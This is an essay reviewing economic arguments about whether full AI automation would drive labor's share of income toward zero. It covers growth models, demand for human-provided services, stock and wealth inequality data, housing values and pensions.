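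### How fast machines could reproduce themselves

In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), Damon Binder, a physicist by training, estimates how fast a fully automated economy could grow if all its output went into expanding it and technology did not otherwise improve. He starts from American government tables that record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. He then adds the equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out, and replaces every worker with robots and computing.

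If robots cost $30,000 each and factories run at an emergency pace, the economy grows by about 79 percent a year after depreciation and doubles in about eleven months. If robots cost ten times as much, computers needed ten times as much power to replace a person, and factories ran at today's pace, the economy would grow by roughly 33 percent a year and double in just over two years.

When owners reinvest everything, the growth rate equals the net return on capital, so these figures can be compared with the return Albrecht's savers require. Subtracting another 30 percentage points for obsolescence leaves nearly 50 percent in the main case, far more than they require, and about 3 percent in the pessimistic case, which is just enough. That subtraction is too large, because official depreciation figures already include some obsolescence, and Binder assumes no progress that could make anything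 obsolete.

Binder finds that poorer ores and construction delays slow this growth but don't prevent it, and that replacing fossil fuels would slow it more. One reader suggested that semiconductor plants, which take years to build, might be the real bottleneck. Binder doubted it but said he hadn't studied the question in detail. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* also points out that today's American economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery and metal to grow at the maximum rate. Binder expects the shift toward machinery and metal to take several years.

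Albrecht also mentions land as a limit, but land can keep capital's share below 100 percent without protecting labor's. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which owners of natural resources, such as land, always receive 5 percent of income. If machines can replace labor and technology keeps improving, capital's share rises to 95 percent and labor's still falls to zero. Each percentage point of technological progress then produces growth of 20 percent a year, compared with about 1.5 percent when capital's share is a third. If machines couldn't make up for scarce resources, growth would eventually stop, and the owners of those resources would receive nearly all income.

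In a note of 8 January, Trammell wrote that a "flying geese" process might slow or even block the acceleration in growth that standard theory predicts. He had explained the idea in an October 2025 interview with Epoch AI. New products begin expensive and take up little of people's spending. As they get cheaper, people spend more on them, until they become so plentiful that their share of spending shrinks again, as happened with food. At any time, most spending therefore goes to things that producers are only moderately good at making. Economists weight each product by its share of spending when they measure growth, so measured growth could be modest even while older products became almost free.

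Trammell knew of nobody else who had formally modeled this process and argued for it, and even he thought it unlikely to prevent acceleration permanently. It would also do little to keep up labor's share, which would still fall, though more slowly, if machines made the new products as well.

### An elasticity that rises with automation

Albrecht also objects that capital can outgrow labor forever only if the elasticity of substitution is above one, and most past estimates are below it. This objection would be decisive if the elasticity were fixed, but Ray and Mookherjee's *Growth, Automation, and the Long-Run Share of Labor* (2020) shows how the economy-wide elasticity could rise even if it stayed below one within every industry.

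The special condition in their model is that machines and robots can make more robots, which limits the price of robots relative to other capital. In an industry that still depends on people, growing demand pushes up wages until robots are cheaper, and then the industry automates. As one industry after another automates, the economy behaves as if the elasticity were above one. Labor's share goes to zero, although real wages may rise indefinitely. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes a similar process, in which capital and labor may be complements at any given level of automation, but machines take over more tasks as data and capital accumulate, until capital dominates production.

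Trammell and Korinek add that robots need not get cheaper for this to happen. In one of their models, with a capital share of one third, firms start buying robots once capital per worker exceeds half the price of a robot that can replace one person. If that robot costs $1 million, the threshold is $500,000 of capital per worker, which ordinary growth would eventually reach.

Ray and Mookherjee's result, much like Albrecht's condition, requires some households to be patient enough to keep investing. Ray and Mookherjee also list four ways labor could keep a positive share. Robots might be unable to reproduce themselves, some industries might be impossible to automate, richer consumers might shift their spending toward things that people make well, or innovation might favor human workers. Trammell and Korinek describe another exception, in which machines multiply rapidly while labor keeps a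 constant share of spending on consumer goods. They set it aside because it requires the elasticity in consumer goods to be exactly one.

Even if labor's share eventually falls to zero, the economy could spend a long time in something like Scenario B first. Jones and Tonetti, who fit a growth model to historical data, find that automation speeds up growth remarkably slowly. Tasks are poor substitutes for one another, and humans improve slowly at the tasks they still perform, so those tasks limit output even after machines have taken over most of the others. Albrecht's case against taxing capital, discussed later, is mainly about this transition.

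### Comparative advantage and wages

Mowshowitz thinks standard economic models don't reflect the premise. Once AIs and robots multiply without limit and can replace all labor, he says, the rest is "basic math". He complains that economists keep assuming people will still be useful for something, and that comparative advantage will then rescue them. His first point assumes that someone would keep paying to build more robots, which Albrecht disputes. His objection about comparative advantage is stronger.

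Comparative advantage is the principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything. Suppose an AI system can write 1,000 reports or handle 100 client calls in a day, while a person can manage ten of either. The person saves the system a tenth of a day by taking calls, but only a hundredth by writing reports. If the system costs $1,000 a day to run, a day of the person's calls is worth up to $100. If the system's cost falls to $100 a day, those calls are worth at most $10. Both sides can still gain from trade, but $10 a day may not be enough to live on. Paul Crowley, whom Mowshowitz quotes, asks why anyone would employ him if a model could do his work for less than the cost of his food.

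Employing people also has costs that the example leaves out. On his podcast, Patel suggested that firms might organize future production around AIs that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in forms people can't read. Trammell agreed that a person doing a tenth of a job could lower the speed or quality of the whole product. If accommodating a worker cost more than $10 a day, nobody would hire them.

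Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what this means for wages. He assumes that computers can eventually do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that total computing power grows without bound. He calls some work, such as energy production and logistics, a bottleneck, meaning that the economy can't keep growing without either more of it or an ever higher price for it. Other work, such as hospitality, crafts and perhaps academic economics, is supplementary, meaning that growth can continue even if the amount of it stays fixed.

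In the long run, computers do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. If only people did one kind, its quantity would stay fixed while everything else grew, and it would soon pay to use computers for it as well. Comparative advantage doesn't prevent this. In trade theory, a country that is large enough produces both goods and sets their relative price, and in Restrepo's model the computers are the large country. If all work is a bottleneck, output becomes:

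output = A × (total computing power + computing power needed to replicate all workers)

A worker's wage equals A times the computing power needed to replace them. This wage stays above zero but stops growing, while output keeps rising with computing power. Supplementary work that remains entirely human pays less than it would cost to automate, because otherwise firms would automate it. Labor's share of income can't exceed the human share of all computing power, human and machine, so it falls to zero as machine computing power grows.

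Judging by the figures Restrepo cites, labor's share could take a while to approach zero. He puts the capacity of all the world's computers at about 10^21 operations per second and that of one human brain at 10^16 to 10^18. Eight billion brains together would have at least 80,000 times the capacity of all computers. Even once computers matched that capacity, labor's share could be as high as one half. Better algorithms would speed up the decline by reducing the computing needed to replace a person, but they would also lower the wage.

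Restrepo also shows that in a competitive market, workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI, because a representative group of them could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. Particular workers could still earn less. If computing is plentiful and progress depends on new algorithms, wages in an occupation can drop suddenly once computers can do the last task that only those workers could do.

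The guarantee holds only if people and computers are the only scarce resources. The zone without AI would also need land and energy, and it would have to outbid the automated economy for them. Trammell and Korinek show that ordinary equipment causes a similar problem. When robots become more productive, investors move money out of the tools and vehicles that workers use and into robots. In an example where equipment earns a third of the income in the sector that employs people, a fourfold rise in robot productivity cuts wages in half unless that sector improves too.

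None of this answers Albrecht directly. Restrepo assumes that computing power grows without bound, whereas Albrecht asks whether investors would keep paying for it.

### Whether capital is becoming self-replicating

Some American data on the network-adjusted capital share bear on this question. This is the share of the money spent on a product that ends up with owners of capital anywhere along its supply chain. Suppose a factory sells a chip for $100, pays $10 in wages, keeps $40 and spends $50 on supplies. Within the factory, capital receives 80 percent of the income, or $40 of the $50 left after buying supplies. But if $40 of the $50 spent on supplies eventually goes to workers at other firms, capital receives only $50 of the $100 in total. Economists can trace these payments through every industry with the kind of government tables that Binder uses. A share of 100 percent would mean that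 the product could still be made without anyone working.

In Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which Trammell helped build, capital's share in electronics was flat or slightly falling as of the July 2026 update. Trammell had put the figure for computers and electronics at about 50 percent in June 2026. The highest capital share in any industry was also flat, and below its peak from earlier this century. The measure counts profits as income from capital, so a chip company could raise it by charging more without automating anything.

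The same tracker rates the rise in the overall capital share as "strong evidence" of transformation, which seems to conflict with Prakken's finding that labor's share hasn't fallen since late 2022. The results differ partly because the lab compares recent figures with the level of the trend in 2010, so a rise before 2020 can still count as strong evidence. Across all 12 indicators, the lab saw no decisive sign of a transformation.

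Trammell told Epoch AI that most such statistics show whether a transformation is already under way rather than predict one. A rising network-adjusted share for semiconductors could give earlier warning, since automated chip production might drive automation elsewhere, but the detailed semiconductor figures come out only every five years. He had also looked only at the United States, and he noted that Japan has automated more in many industries.

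## Whether people would keep paying for human work

In most of the models in the last section, buyers don't care whether a person or a machine did the work, but for some purchases real buyers do. Someone who pays for a concert, a therapy session or a visit from a priest may want a human there, which a robot can't provide however skilled it becomes. Trammell calls such things human-intrinsic goods. If people spent more and more of their income on them while machines made everything else cheap, labor's share could stay high after full automation, or even rise.

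Thompson made this case in early January 2026 in *AI and the Human Condition*, an article in his newsletter, Stratechery. He thinks listeners value a podcaster's mistakes because a particular person made them. He expects most people to keep preferring human lovers to robots, so he thinks courtship and the status games around it will survive, and nobody will impress a partner with something any robot can make. He also predicts that a flood of good AI art will make human art more valuable. As early evidence, he noted that Sora, OpenAI's app for AI-made videos, had dropped to 59th place in the App Store, behind at least ten apps built around people.

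One app's ranking in one month is weak evidence, and so is Thompson's historical argument. The share of Americans working in agriculture fell from 81 percent in 1810 to 1 percent two centuries later, as people moved into jobs that nobody in 1810 could have imagined. But machines couldn't do those jobs when they first appeared. After full automation they could, so new jobs would keep people employed only if customers insisted on a human.

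Séb Krier of Google DeepMind has offered two reasons for optimism. One is comparative advantage. According to *On comparative advantage and AGI*, he built an interactive tool to illustrate it, but acknowledged under his post that comparative advantage is not enough to ensure that people flourish. His other argument, which is more useful here, is that provenance (who made a thing and how) would stay scarce even if nothing else did.

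### The relational sector

Imas gives the most detailed version of the argument in *What will be scarce?*. He describes a "relational sector" of goods and services that are worth more because a human provides them. It includes artists, but also teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers, trainers, guides and clergy. A job can belong to this sector even if machines take over most of its tasks. Software might fill in a doctor's insurance forms and make the diagnosis, while patients still pay extra for a doctor to deliver the news and answer their questions.

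Imas thinks that labor's share of income may well shrink, but that demand for human contact will keep it substantial.

Imas's main evidence is how spending changes as countries grow richer. In 1900 about 40 percent of American workers were in farming, and now fewer than 2 percent are. When food gets cheaper, a family spends a smaller part of its budget on it, because people can eat only so much. Economists call this the price effect. The family also has money left over for things it couldn't afford before, such as restaurant meals or piano lessons, which is the income effect. Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri estimated in 2021 that income effects explain over 75 percent of the historical shift in spending among farming, manufacturing and services. Imas concludes that if richer people want more human contact, they'll spend more on it even if machines spread through every industry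 at the same pace.

That "if" needs separate support, because services also include banking, insurance and software, where few customers want to deal with a person. Imas cites the American survey of household spending for 2022, in which the highest-earning fifth of households spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the lowest-earning fifth. The gap was much wider for in-person dining, entertainment and education. But a family that hires a tutor may just want good teaching, which until recently only people could provide, so we can't tell from these figures whether households bought such services because they wanted a person to provide them or because machines couldn't yet do so.

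Cases where a capable machine already exists are more informative, but the evidence from them is mixed. Starbucks spent years automating its coffee-making, then reversed course and hired more baristas per store. Its chief executive said handwritten notes on cups, ceramic mugs and better seats had persuaded customers to stay. People also spend more to watch humans play chess than to watch stronger chess programs. But many passengers prefer a driverless Waymo to an Uber with a driver, and Trammell expects that nearly everyone eventually will.

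The size of the sector is also uncertain. Imas notes that the services he counts as relational, including education, care and hospitality, employ nearly 50 million Americans. But a care home could automate cleaning, lifting, medication and record-keeping, and employ people only to keep residents company. If company takes up a fifth of staff hours today, the home would need only a fifth as many hours, and total wages would fall unless residents paid much more per hour. Imas thinks they would pay more in something like this way, because the human part of the service would become the main thing they were buying.

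### What experiments have found

Imas attributes this demand to people wanting things partly because others can't have them. In *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (2023), Imas and Kristóf Madarász found that people would pay more for a good when the experimenters barred more of the other participants from getting it. In some experiments, the amount people would pay roughly doubled. Participants were anonymous and the experimenters chose at random whom to exclude, so nobody was showing off or taking scarcity as a sign of quality. This desire is hard to satisfy because it depends on what other people lack.

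Machines can make exclusive things too, so this result alone doesn't imply an advantage for human workers. A later experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel connects exclusivity to human work. Participants bid real money for a physical art print. The experimenters told some of them that a person had made it and others that AI had, and described it as either the only copy or one of 500. Each participant saw only one version, so nobody compared a human print with an AI print directly.

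Being the only copy added 44 percent to the value of the human print and 21 percent to that of the AI print. If both had sold for $50 as one of 500, the unique human print would have sold for $72 and the unique AI print for about $60. (On Patel's podcast, Imas said the number of copies made no difference for AI prints, which conflicts with the 21 percent in his essay.) Imas thinks AI makes any work seem reproducible, however few copies exist. He also said bids for the human print fell when there were 500 copies because buyers no longer felt a connection with the artist. If he is right, the premium should be largest for work that a person does for one customer at a time, such as nursing or tutoring, and smallest for recordings and other mass-market products.

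Many other experiments have varied only the label. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews studies in which people liked the same paintings less, and rated them less beautiful, profound and valuable, when they believed AI had made them. In one study this happened even though participants said they couldn't tell the works apart. Researchers have found similar effects for music and the credibility of news headlines.

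But people don't always pay less for work they rate lower. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people the first part of a short story and told them that either a human or an AI had written it. Readers who believed it was AI-written found it less authentic and less evocative, but they gave up just as much of their payment for taking part to read the ending. According to Bowdoin College's *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (2025), 40 percent of participants had said they would pay less for AI-written work. Columbia Business School describes experiments with 28 images, half by artists such as Paul Gauguin and Andy Warhol and half by AI in similar styles. People paid a premium for human art only when they saw it beside art labeled as AI-made.

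The premium for human work exists, but it depends on circumstances. Nearly all the evidence for it comes from art and writing, while Imas's argument depends mostly on care, teaching and hospitality.

### How a mild preference could keep labor's share high

Trammell gave his own answer on 27 March 2026, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, which the research group Forethought published. He concedes that it is too quick to infer a vanishing labor share from the fact that robots will outnumber people and be able to do everything people can. To show why, he imagines consumers who buy only two things, K units of machine-made goods and L units of human services, and whose satisfaction is:

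u = 10 × (1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

These consumers don't care much about human services. Machine-made goods alone can bring them up to 10 units of satisfaction, and human services can never add more than 1. But the satisfaction from one more unit of machine-made goods is 10 × e^−K, which shrinks quickly as K grows, while the satisfaction from one more unit of human services is e^−L, which stays the same if the number of workers does. Prices have to be proportional to these amounts, because otherwise people would buy more of one thing and less of the other. Therefore:

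labor's share = L × e^−L ÷ (L × e^−L + 10 × K × e^−K)

With L fixed at 1, the results are:

| Machine-made goods (K) | Price of one unit, measured in human services | Labor's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.18 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.0012 | 99% |

Between the last two rows, the quantity of machine-made goods doubles and their price falls by more than 99 percent, so total spending on them collapses. People already have nearly all the satisfaction that machines can give them, so they spend almost everything on the small additional pleasure of human company. Trammell points out that the same happens with any formula where satisfaction from machine-made goods has an upper limit. The share of spending that goes to machine-made goods falls if the value of another unit drops by more than half each time the quantity doubles, and stays constant if the value drops by exactly half.

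Human services are also a luxury in this economy. When K is 5 and L is 1 for each person, people with less than about 38 percent of the average budget buy no human services. People with enormous budgets spend about five sixths of their money on them.

Standard growth models rule this out through two simplifying assumptions. One is that the economy produces a single good, output, which people can either consume or turn into new capital one for one. Labor's share can then stay high only if workers remain a bottleneck in making everything, including robots, which is implausible once robots can build robots. Trammell prefers to model the production of consumer goods and capital separately. Robots could then multiply without human help while consumers still wanted human musicians, and the price of a robot would fall steeply relative to the price of a concert.

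The other assumption is that people divide their budgets in the same proportions however rich they are. Economists use it because it lets them add all consumer goods together, but it rules out luxuries, meaning goods that take up a larger share of spending as people get richer.

The table covers only consumption. If people spent 99 percent of their consumption budget on human services but invested half of all income in machines built by other machines, labor would receive about half of total income. Even so, the example shows that full automation in the technical sense wouldn't push labor's share to zero unless consumers also kept wanting more of what machines provide.

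### Competition for spending

Trammell nonetheless expects labor's share to fall toward zero, though he expects a taste for human services to slow the decline. One reason is that other things will stay scarce too, including minerals, natural beaches, historical artifacts, restricted road lanes and goods under patent. People could spend on these what the simple example has them spend on workers. In the United States, mining is 1.2 percent of GDP, while arts, entertainment and recreation are 1.1 percent, and little more than half of that goes to wages. But this comparison counts only the narrowest group of human-intrinsic jobs, and adding even a small part of the value of teaching and nursing would change it a great deal.

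Contests could absorb a lot of capital. Suppose two rival countries have 100 military drones each. Ten more would raise one country's share of the total from 50 to about 52 percent. If each had 1,000, the same gain would take 100 more, so a single drone would be worth a tenth as much and total spending on drones would stay the same. In that case contests would stop labor's share from rising to 100 percent without driving it to zero. But if the side with more drones almost always wins, an extra drone keeps its value however many there are, and military spending could come to dominate the economy. In lawsuits, by contrast, more lawyers (or legal AIs) may make little difference once both sides have spent enough, because the evidence then decides the case. Trammell also counts hacking, marketing and political or religious persuasion as contests.

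Some people might also never have enough of certain things that capital can provide. Trammell mentions extra years of life and happy artificial minds, which some philanthropists would use every spare machine to create. An owner who never tired of accumulating capital would have the same effect.

His argument about time is less familiar. Economists since Gary Becker in 1965 have treated time as part of the cost of consumption, and Trammell says he would pay not to watch most movies, because he has better things to do. He illustrates the effect on human services with another formula, in which L is now the fraction of a person's time spent on them and N is the quality of what machines offer:

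u = (1 − L) × N × (1 − e^−K) + L

When capital is plentiful, an hour of machine-made entertainment is worth about N, and an hour with a human performer is worth 1. People choose the performer if N is 0.5, but if inventors raise N to 2, nobody would choose the performer even for free. Appetite, physical stamina and room in the house limit consumption just as time does. A human-cooked meal leaves less appetite for a better machine-made one, and a handmade chair takes the place of a more comfortable machine-made one.

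This objection is serious for Thompson's podcasts and for live entertainment generally, but weaker for human contact that comes with something else. A waiter who serves a machine-cooked dinner takes no extra time from the diner, and a patient spends time hearing a diagnosis whoever delivers it. Imas accepts that time sets some limit on demand, but he thinks that limit is far off.

### Machines that invent new goods

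Trammell's most important argument is that the simple example assumes a fixed range of machine-made goods. His evidence is economist Joachim Hubmer's 2023 study of 362 categories of goods in the United States, *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*. Hubmer finds that richer households spend a larger part of their budgets on things whose supply chains use a lot of labor, and that capital goods have become cheaper relative to consumer goods. Both should have raised labor's share of income as the country grew richer, but it fell. Hubmer attributes the fall to new technology, which allowed capital to be used in more ways within each category.

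Imas cites the same study in support of his own position, since it shows that growth creates demand for labor-intensive work even when labor's overall share is falling. Whether that share keeps falling in the long run depends on what kind of technology caused the decline. If American firms were mostly making the same things with fewer people, the decline will eventually stop, because after full automation the only jobs left are those in which buyers want a human. If capital gained because new machine-made goods drew customers away from old ones, the decline could continue indefinitely. Trammell believes these new goods explain much of the decline, but he acknowledges that Hubmer doesn't describe the data in those terms.

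Coca-Cola is one of his examples. If 7Up were the only other soda, and producers made more and more of it while the supply of Coke stayed fixed, Coke's share of soda spending would eventually rise. The Coca-Cola Company is in an even stronger position, because it can choose the most profitable quantity to sell. Yet the original drink's share of American soda sales fell from over 50 percent in 1940 to under 20 percent today. Rivals invented new drinks that each attracted some customers, rather than just making more of a single alternative.

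The other example is Mongolia in the year 1000. An economist there could have reasoned that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, that a song would always need a singer, and that singing would therefore take up nearly all spending. A thousand years later, singing's share of spending is still close to zero, because people invented cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace.

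To allow for inventions, Trammell replaces the fixed limit of 10 with a number N that can grow:

u = N × (1 − e^−K/N) + (1 − e^−L)

If N and K both start at 10 and L is 1, labor's share is 9 percent. If capital then grows tenfold and nobody invents anything, labor's share rises to 99 percent, as it did in the earlier table. If inventions also raise N tenfold, labor's share falls to 1 percent. To keep it at 9 percent, N would have to roughly triple. The next tenfold increase in capital would require N to rise almost sixfold, and later ones still more. Inventors would therefore have to keep finding new uses for capital nearly as fast as capital itself grew. Trammell thinks intelligent machines could do this for an extremely long time, partly because they could do the research themselves.

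Computing doesn't fit this view well. On the podcast Patel said that the number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold, while Charles Jones has found that the share of the economy spent on computing has been falling. Few products have attracted more new uses, yet those uses didn't keep pace with supply. AI may be reversing the decline, but for decades computing behaved like the machine-made goods in Trammell's first formula.

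The analogy with Coke also treats human services as one fixed product, but people invent new services for one another too. Imas expects many jobs of this kind that don't exist yet, and notes in *Someday we will all be artists* that six in ten of today's jobs didn't exist in 1940. Trammell would reply that intelligent machines will invent more. He compares the attachment to human providers with people's loyalty to champagne from Champagne or beer from Trappist monks, which lets producers charge more but hasn't stopped newcomers from taking most of the market. He admits that human identity could turn out to be different, and that it's conceivable that even a quintillion-dollar effort would fail to produce entertainment that people prefer to Lionel Messi or Magnus Carlsen.

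### Where Imas and Trammell disagree

Imas first said that his essay was about which industries would grow, while Trammell was asking what would happen to labor's share in the very long run. Trammell objected in the comments that, in that case, his own question was the one that mattered for labor's share. After several exchanges, Imas agreed that he had overstated the difference. Both want to know whether new machine-made goods will draw spending away from human work faster than rising incomes increase spending on it.

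Much of the exchange was about billionaires. Imas observed that the very rich buy handmade clothes, art by known artists and hand-prepared food, although they could have anything machines make. Trammell answered that the rich have spent more than others on such things since the Dark Ages, yet the share of spending that goes to human performers is still about zero, even though people are now hundreds of times richer. The spending of someone with 40 times the average income in medieval England would have been a poor guide to how an American with $40,000 spends it today. Imas replied that today's rich still choose people even though they have mass-produced alternatives, which the medieval rich lacked. But they can't choose products that don't exist yet, so Trammell's argument is stronger on this point.

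Imas's stronger reply is that performers are the wrong group to count, because medicine, education and cafés also have a human element and make up far more of the economy than singing does. Trammell conceded that, if so, the relational share of spending may have risen a lot over time and could keep rising.

Trammell and Imas agreed on more on Patel's podcast in June 2026 than they had in the comments. Trammell expects that some goods will eventually need no human work anywhere in their supply chains, and he thinks Imas agrees. He said the effect on capital's overall share is ambiguous, because people might tire of those goods faster than their quantity grows. Imas accepted that if machine-made varieties multiply quickly enough and human ones don't, labor's share goes to zero. Trammell called a small role for human services his central prediction but added that it could go either way. Imas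 declined to make a forecast, saying economists have been terrible at forecasting this since David Ricardo worried about machines in the 1820s.

Imas wants data instead. He would offer people two versions of the same service, one fully automated and one in which a human still does a single task, and measure how much more they would pay for the human. Repeating this across many occupations would show which jobs are relational. He also wants better records of which jobs appear and disappear, and of how demand responds to prices. He says his story doesn't work if the premium for a human is small or exists in only a few occupations.

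Patel pointed out that nobody can survey demand for a drug that AIs haven't invented yet, and Imas agreed. Imas's experiments could therefore show that he is wrong, but not that he is right about the long run. Trammell's argument depends on how spending changes over decades or centuries as new products arrive. The most relevant data would track the share of spending that goes to the human part of medicine, teaching or hospitality. If that share kept rising while machine-made alternatives improved, that would be strong evidence against Trammell's argument.

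Imas considered the objection that tastes may change, so that people come to see an AI therapist as the better product. He suggested that natural selection would work against this, because people who want human company are more likely to find a partner and have children. Patel replied that this would depend on how people reproduce in the future.

Even a substantial labor share might not help most workers much. Trammell notes that it could consist almost entirely of payments to a few star entertainers. Some readers of Imas's essay asked who would buy relational services if a few owners had most of the money. An owner who is awake for sixteen hours a day and always has ten people attending would use 160 hours of human service a day, which is full-time work for about twenty people. If one person in a thousand owned nearly everything and each employed twenty people, about 2 percent of the population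 would have these jobs, and competition from everyone else would hold down their pay. Demand for human work would be much broader if ordinary people also had income from capital.

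## Who owns capital when automation arrives

Most people own little capital today, which would matter much more if wages became a negligible part of income. Suppose the richest tenth of a population own 70 percent of its capital and earn 25 percent of its wages. When 30 percent of total income goes to capital, they receive 38.5 percent of the total. If capital's share rises to 90 percent and nothing else changes, they receive 65.5 percent. At 100 percent, they would receive 70 percent, the same as their share of the capital.

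Trammell and Patel argue that if all Americans held their wealth in the same form, such as shares in one fund that owned everything, full automation would raise the Gini coefficient for income from 0.42 to about 0.75, today's figure for wealth. They expect the actual figure to be higher, because the rich own more of the kinds of capital that automation should make more productive.

### How unequal ownership is now

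The wealth figure of 0.75 holds up well. Fortune (2026) reports that UBS now puts the American wealth Gini at 0.77, the sixth highest of the 56 markets it tracks. Average wealth per adult is $696,277, while the median is $68,998. The small difference between the two Gini figures doesn't show that inequality has risen, since UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* (2026) says that changes in method make some comparisons with earlier editions impossible. Other data do show an increase. According to Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026), the richest 1 percent of households held 31.7 percent of national wealth in the third quarter of 2025, after three years of large stock market gains.

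The 0.42 for income is harder to check because it depends on what counts as income. The main measure in the Census Bureau's *Income in the United States* is before tax and excludes benefits in kind, such as food assistance. Incomes look more equal after taxes and benefits. But the choice of measure affects only the starting point of the forecast, since the end point depends on who owns capital.

Trammell and Patel found no published Gini coefficient for stocks, so they calculated one from the shares held by four groups in 2023. The poorest 50 percent of households owned 1 percent of publicly traded stock, the poorest 90 percent owned 7 percent, and the poorest 99 percent owned 46 percent. If everyone within a group owns the same amount, each group's share of the population is multiplied by the sum of the running totals just before and just after it:

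Gini = 1 − [0.50 × (0 + 0.01) + 0.40 × (0.01 + 0.07) + 0.09 × (0.07 + 0.46) + 0.01 × (0.46 + 1)] = 0.90

Current data give a slightly lower result. In the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*, households between the 50th and 90th percentiles of wealth hold 11.6 percent, about twice the essay's figure. Their share was also about 12 percent in 2023, so a change since then doesn't explain the difference. The shares of the top two groups below come from dollar amounts in the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%* and its matching series for the next 9 percent.

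| Households, ranked by wealth | Trammell and Patel, 2023 | Federal Reserve, third quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | 50% |
| Next 9% | 39% | 37% |
| Next 40% | 6% | 12% |
| Bottom half | 1% | 1% |
| Gini if holdings within each group are equal | 0.90 | 0.87 |

Given the four groups' shares of stock, Trammell and Patel's Gini coefficient of 0.90 is a lower bound, although they say it isn't. Treating holdings within each group as equal has the same effect as moving stock from people with more to people with less, which can only lower the coefficient. Inequality within the richest 1 percent adds very little, though they cite it as a reason to think the true figure is probably well over 0.9. Even if a single household owned all of that group's stock, the coefficient would rise by only about 0.005, because the group is such a small part of the population.

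Differences among everyone else matter more. If half of the "next 40 percent" and four fifths of the bottom half owned no stock, the Federal Reserve's figures would also give 0.90. So "about 0.9" is reasonable, though "well over" 0.9 is hard to justify.

### Houses and the land under them

Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans. Trammell and Patel consider a cheap house "almost uniquely ill-suited" to benefit from automation. It doesn't help produce computers, robots or energy, and it isn't a luxury that the very rich will compete for. They might bid up the price of a beautiful beach, but not those of the million or so family homes around Kansas City.

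Trammell and Patel compare house prices with the price of pasture in Montana to show how little of a house's price comes from land as such. They put the median American house at $411,000 and an acre of pasture at about $920. At that price, a fifth of an acre, enough for a house and garden, would cost $184. Nearly all of a typical home's value must therefore come from the building or from being near other people, and they expect both to matter less.

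Trammell and Patel are probably right that the building would lose value, because an old house can't sell for much more than a similar new one nearby. If the building accounts for $250,000 of a $411,000 house, and robots learn to put up an equivalent for $50,000, the house is worth about $211,000, assuming the land keeps its price. The owner can still live there, but can no longer sell the house for enough to buy many of the assets that have risen in value.

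Being near other people may keep its value better. Some of that value comes from jobs, which full automation would make less important, but people also pay to live near friends, good schools and restaurants. If they still want human teachers, nurses and musicians, as Imas expects, they will want to live near them. Patel predicted on his podcast that proximity would lose its importance, but he made an exception for "relational stuff". The forecast about houses therefore depends partly on whether people will keep wanting services from humans.

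The record since the Second World War also counts against the forecast. Rognlie traced the whole rise in the capital share to housing, while machines were becoming far more capable. But those gains came from scarce land, and a family in Kansas City owns much less of it than a family in central London. Trammell and Patel's argument is stronger for cheap houses where land is plentiful than for housing in general.

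A house can also lose value without its rent falling. Suppose it could be let for $20,000 a year. A buyer might pay $400,000 for that income if safe investments earn 5 percent, but only $100,000 if they earn 20 percent. Higher interest rates also lower the price of company shares, which is why Trammell and Patel say that stock prices may fall even as dividends rise. A share that pays $5 a year is worth $100 when the interest rate is 5 percent. If the dividend triples and the rate rises to 20 percent, the share is worth $75. It has lost a quarter of its value, compared with three quarters for the house, and its owner's income has tripled.

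### Pensions and public benefits

Many Americans who never buy shares own some through a pension. *58% of Americans Own Stocks* (Beren, 2026) reports that 58 percent of families held stock in 2022, either directly or through retirement accounts and mutual funds, which matches the essay's figure of 42 percent with none. Far fewer families choose individual companies. *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025* (Beren, 2026) reports that direct ownership fell from 21 percent in 2022 to 19 percent in 2025, although the typical direct holding rose by 83 percent to $30,000.

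The table above leaves out pensions, of which the rich own a much smaller share. In a defined-contribution plan, such as a 401(k), workers and employers pay into an account that the worker owns, and its value depends on its investments. Two series under the Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements* imply that the richest 1 percent hold about 12 percent of this money, compared with about half of the stock outside pensions. People with these accounts would share in rising profits if the accounts held stock in the companies earning them.

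A defined-benefit pension instead promises a fixed income, which protects a retired teacher from the loss of wages. These pensions are distributed even more equally, with the richest 1 percent holding about 7 percent of the total, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Benefit Pension Entitlements*. But if automation makes the pension fund's investments soar, the gain usually goes to the employer or the taxpayers who guaranteed the pension, rather than to the teacher.

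Social Security, the American state pension, works in much the same way, and wealth statistics usually leave it out. A benefit of $24,000 a year for twenty years is worth about $357,000 today at an interest rate of 3 percent. That is five times the median adult's wealth, so counting it would make the quarter of Americans who have no net wealth look less poor. At an interest rate of 30 percent, the same benefit is worth about $80,000. The pensioner can buy as much as before, but someone with $357,000 to invest could now earn $107,000 a year without touching the principal.

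Benefits also depend on future laws and revenue. Governments now raise much of their money by taxing wages, and Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) point out in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* that labor-saving technology shrinks this revenue just as more people need help. Public benefits could still limit inequality after full automation, but only if governments found the money elsewhere. Trammell and Patel's forecast assumes that governments do not redistribute in this way.

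### Why poor countries might stop catching up

Trammell and Patel say that for about 75 years the poorest countries have, on average, grown faster than the richest, because they had plenty of workers and too little for them to work with. In a town with ten tailors and one sewing machine, a second machine lets another tailor produce many times as much. Rich countries, where every tailor already has a machine, have to invent something new to grow quickly, whereas poor ones can import what already exists. (Trammell and Patel add that this also takes suitable institutions, education and culture, which is one reason it often fails.)

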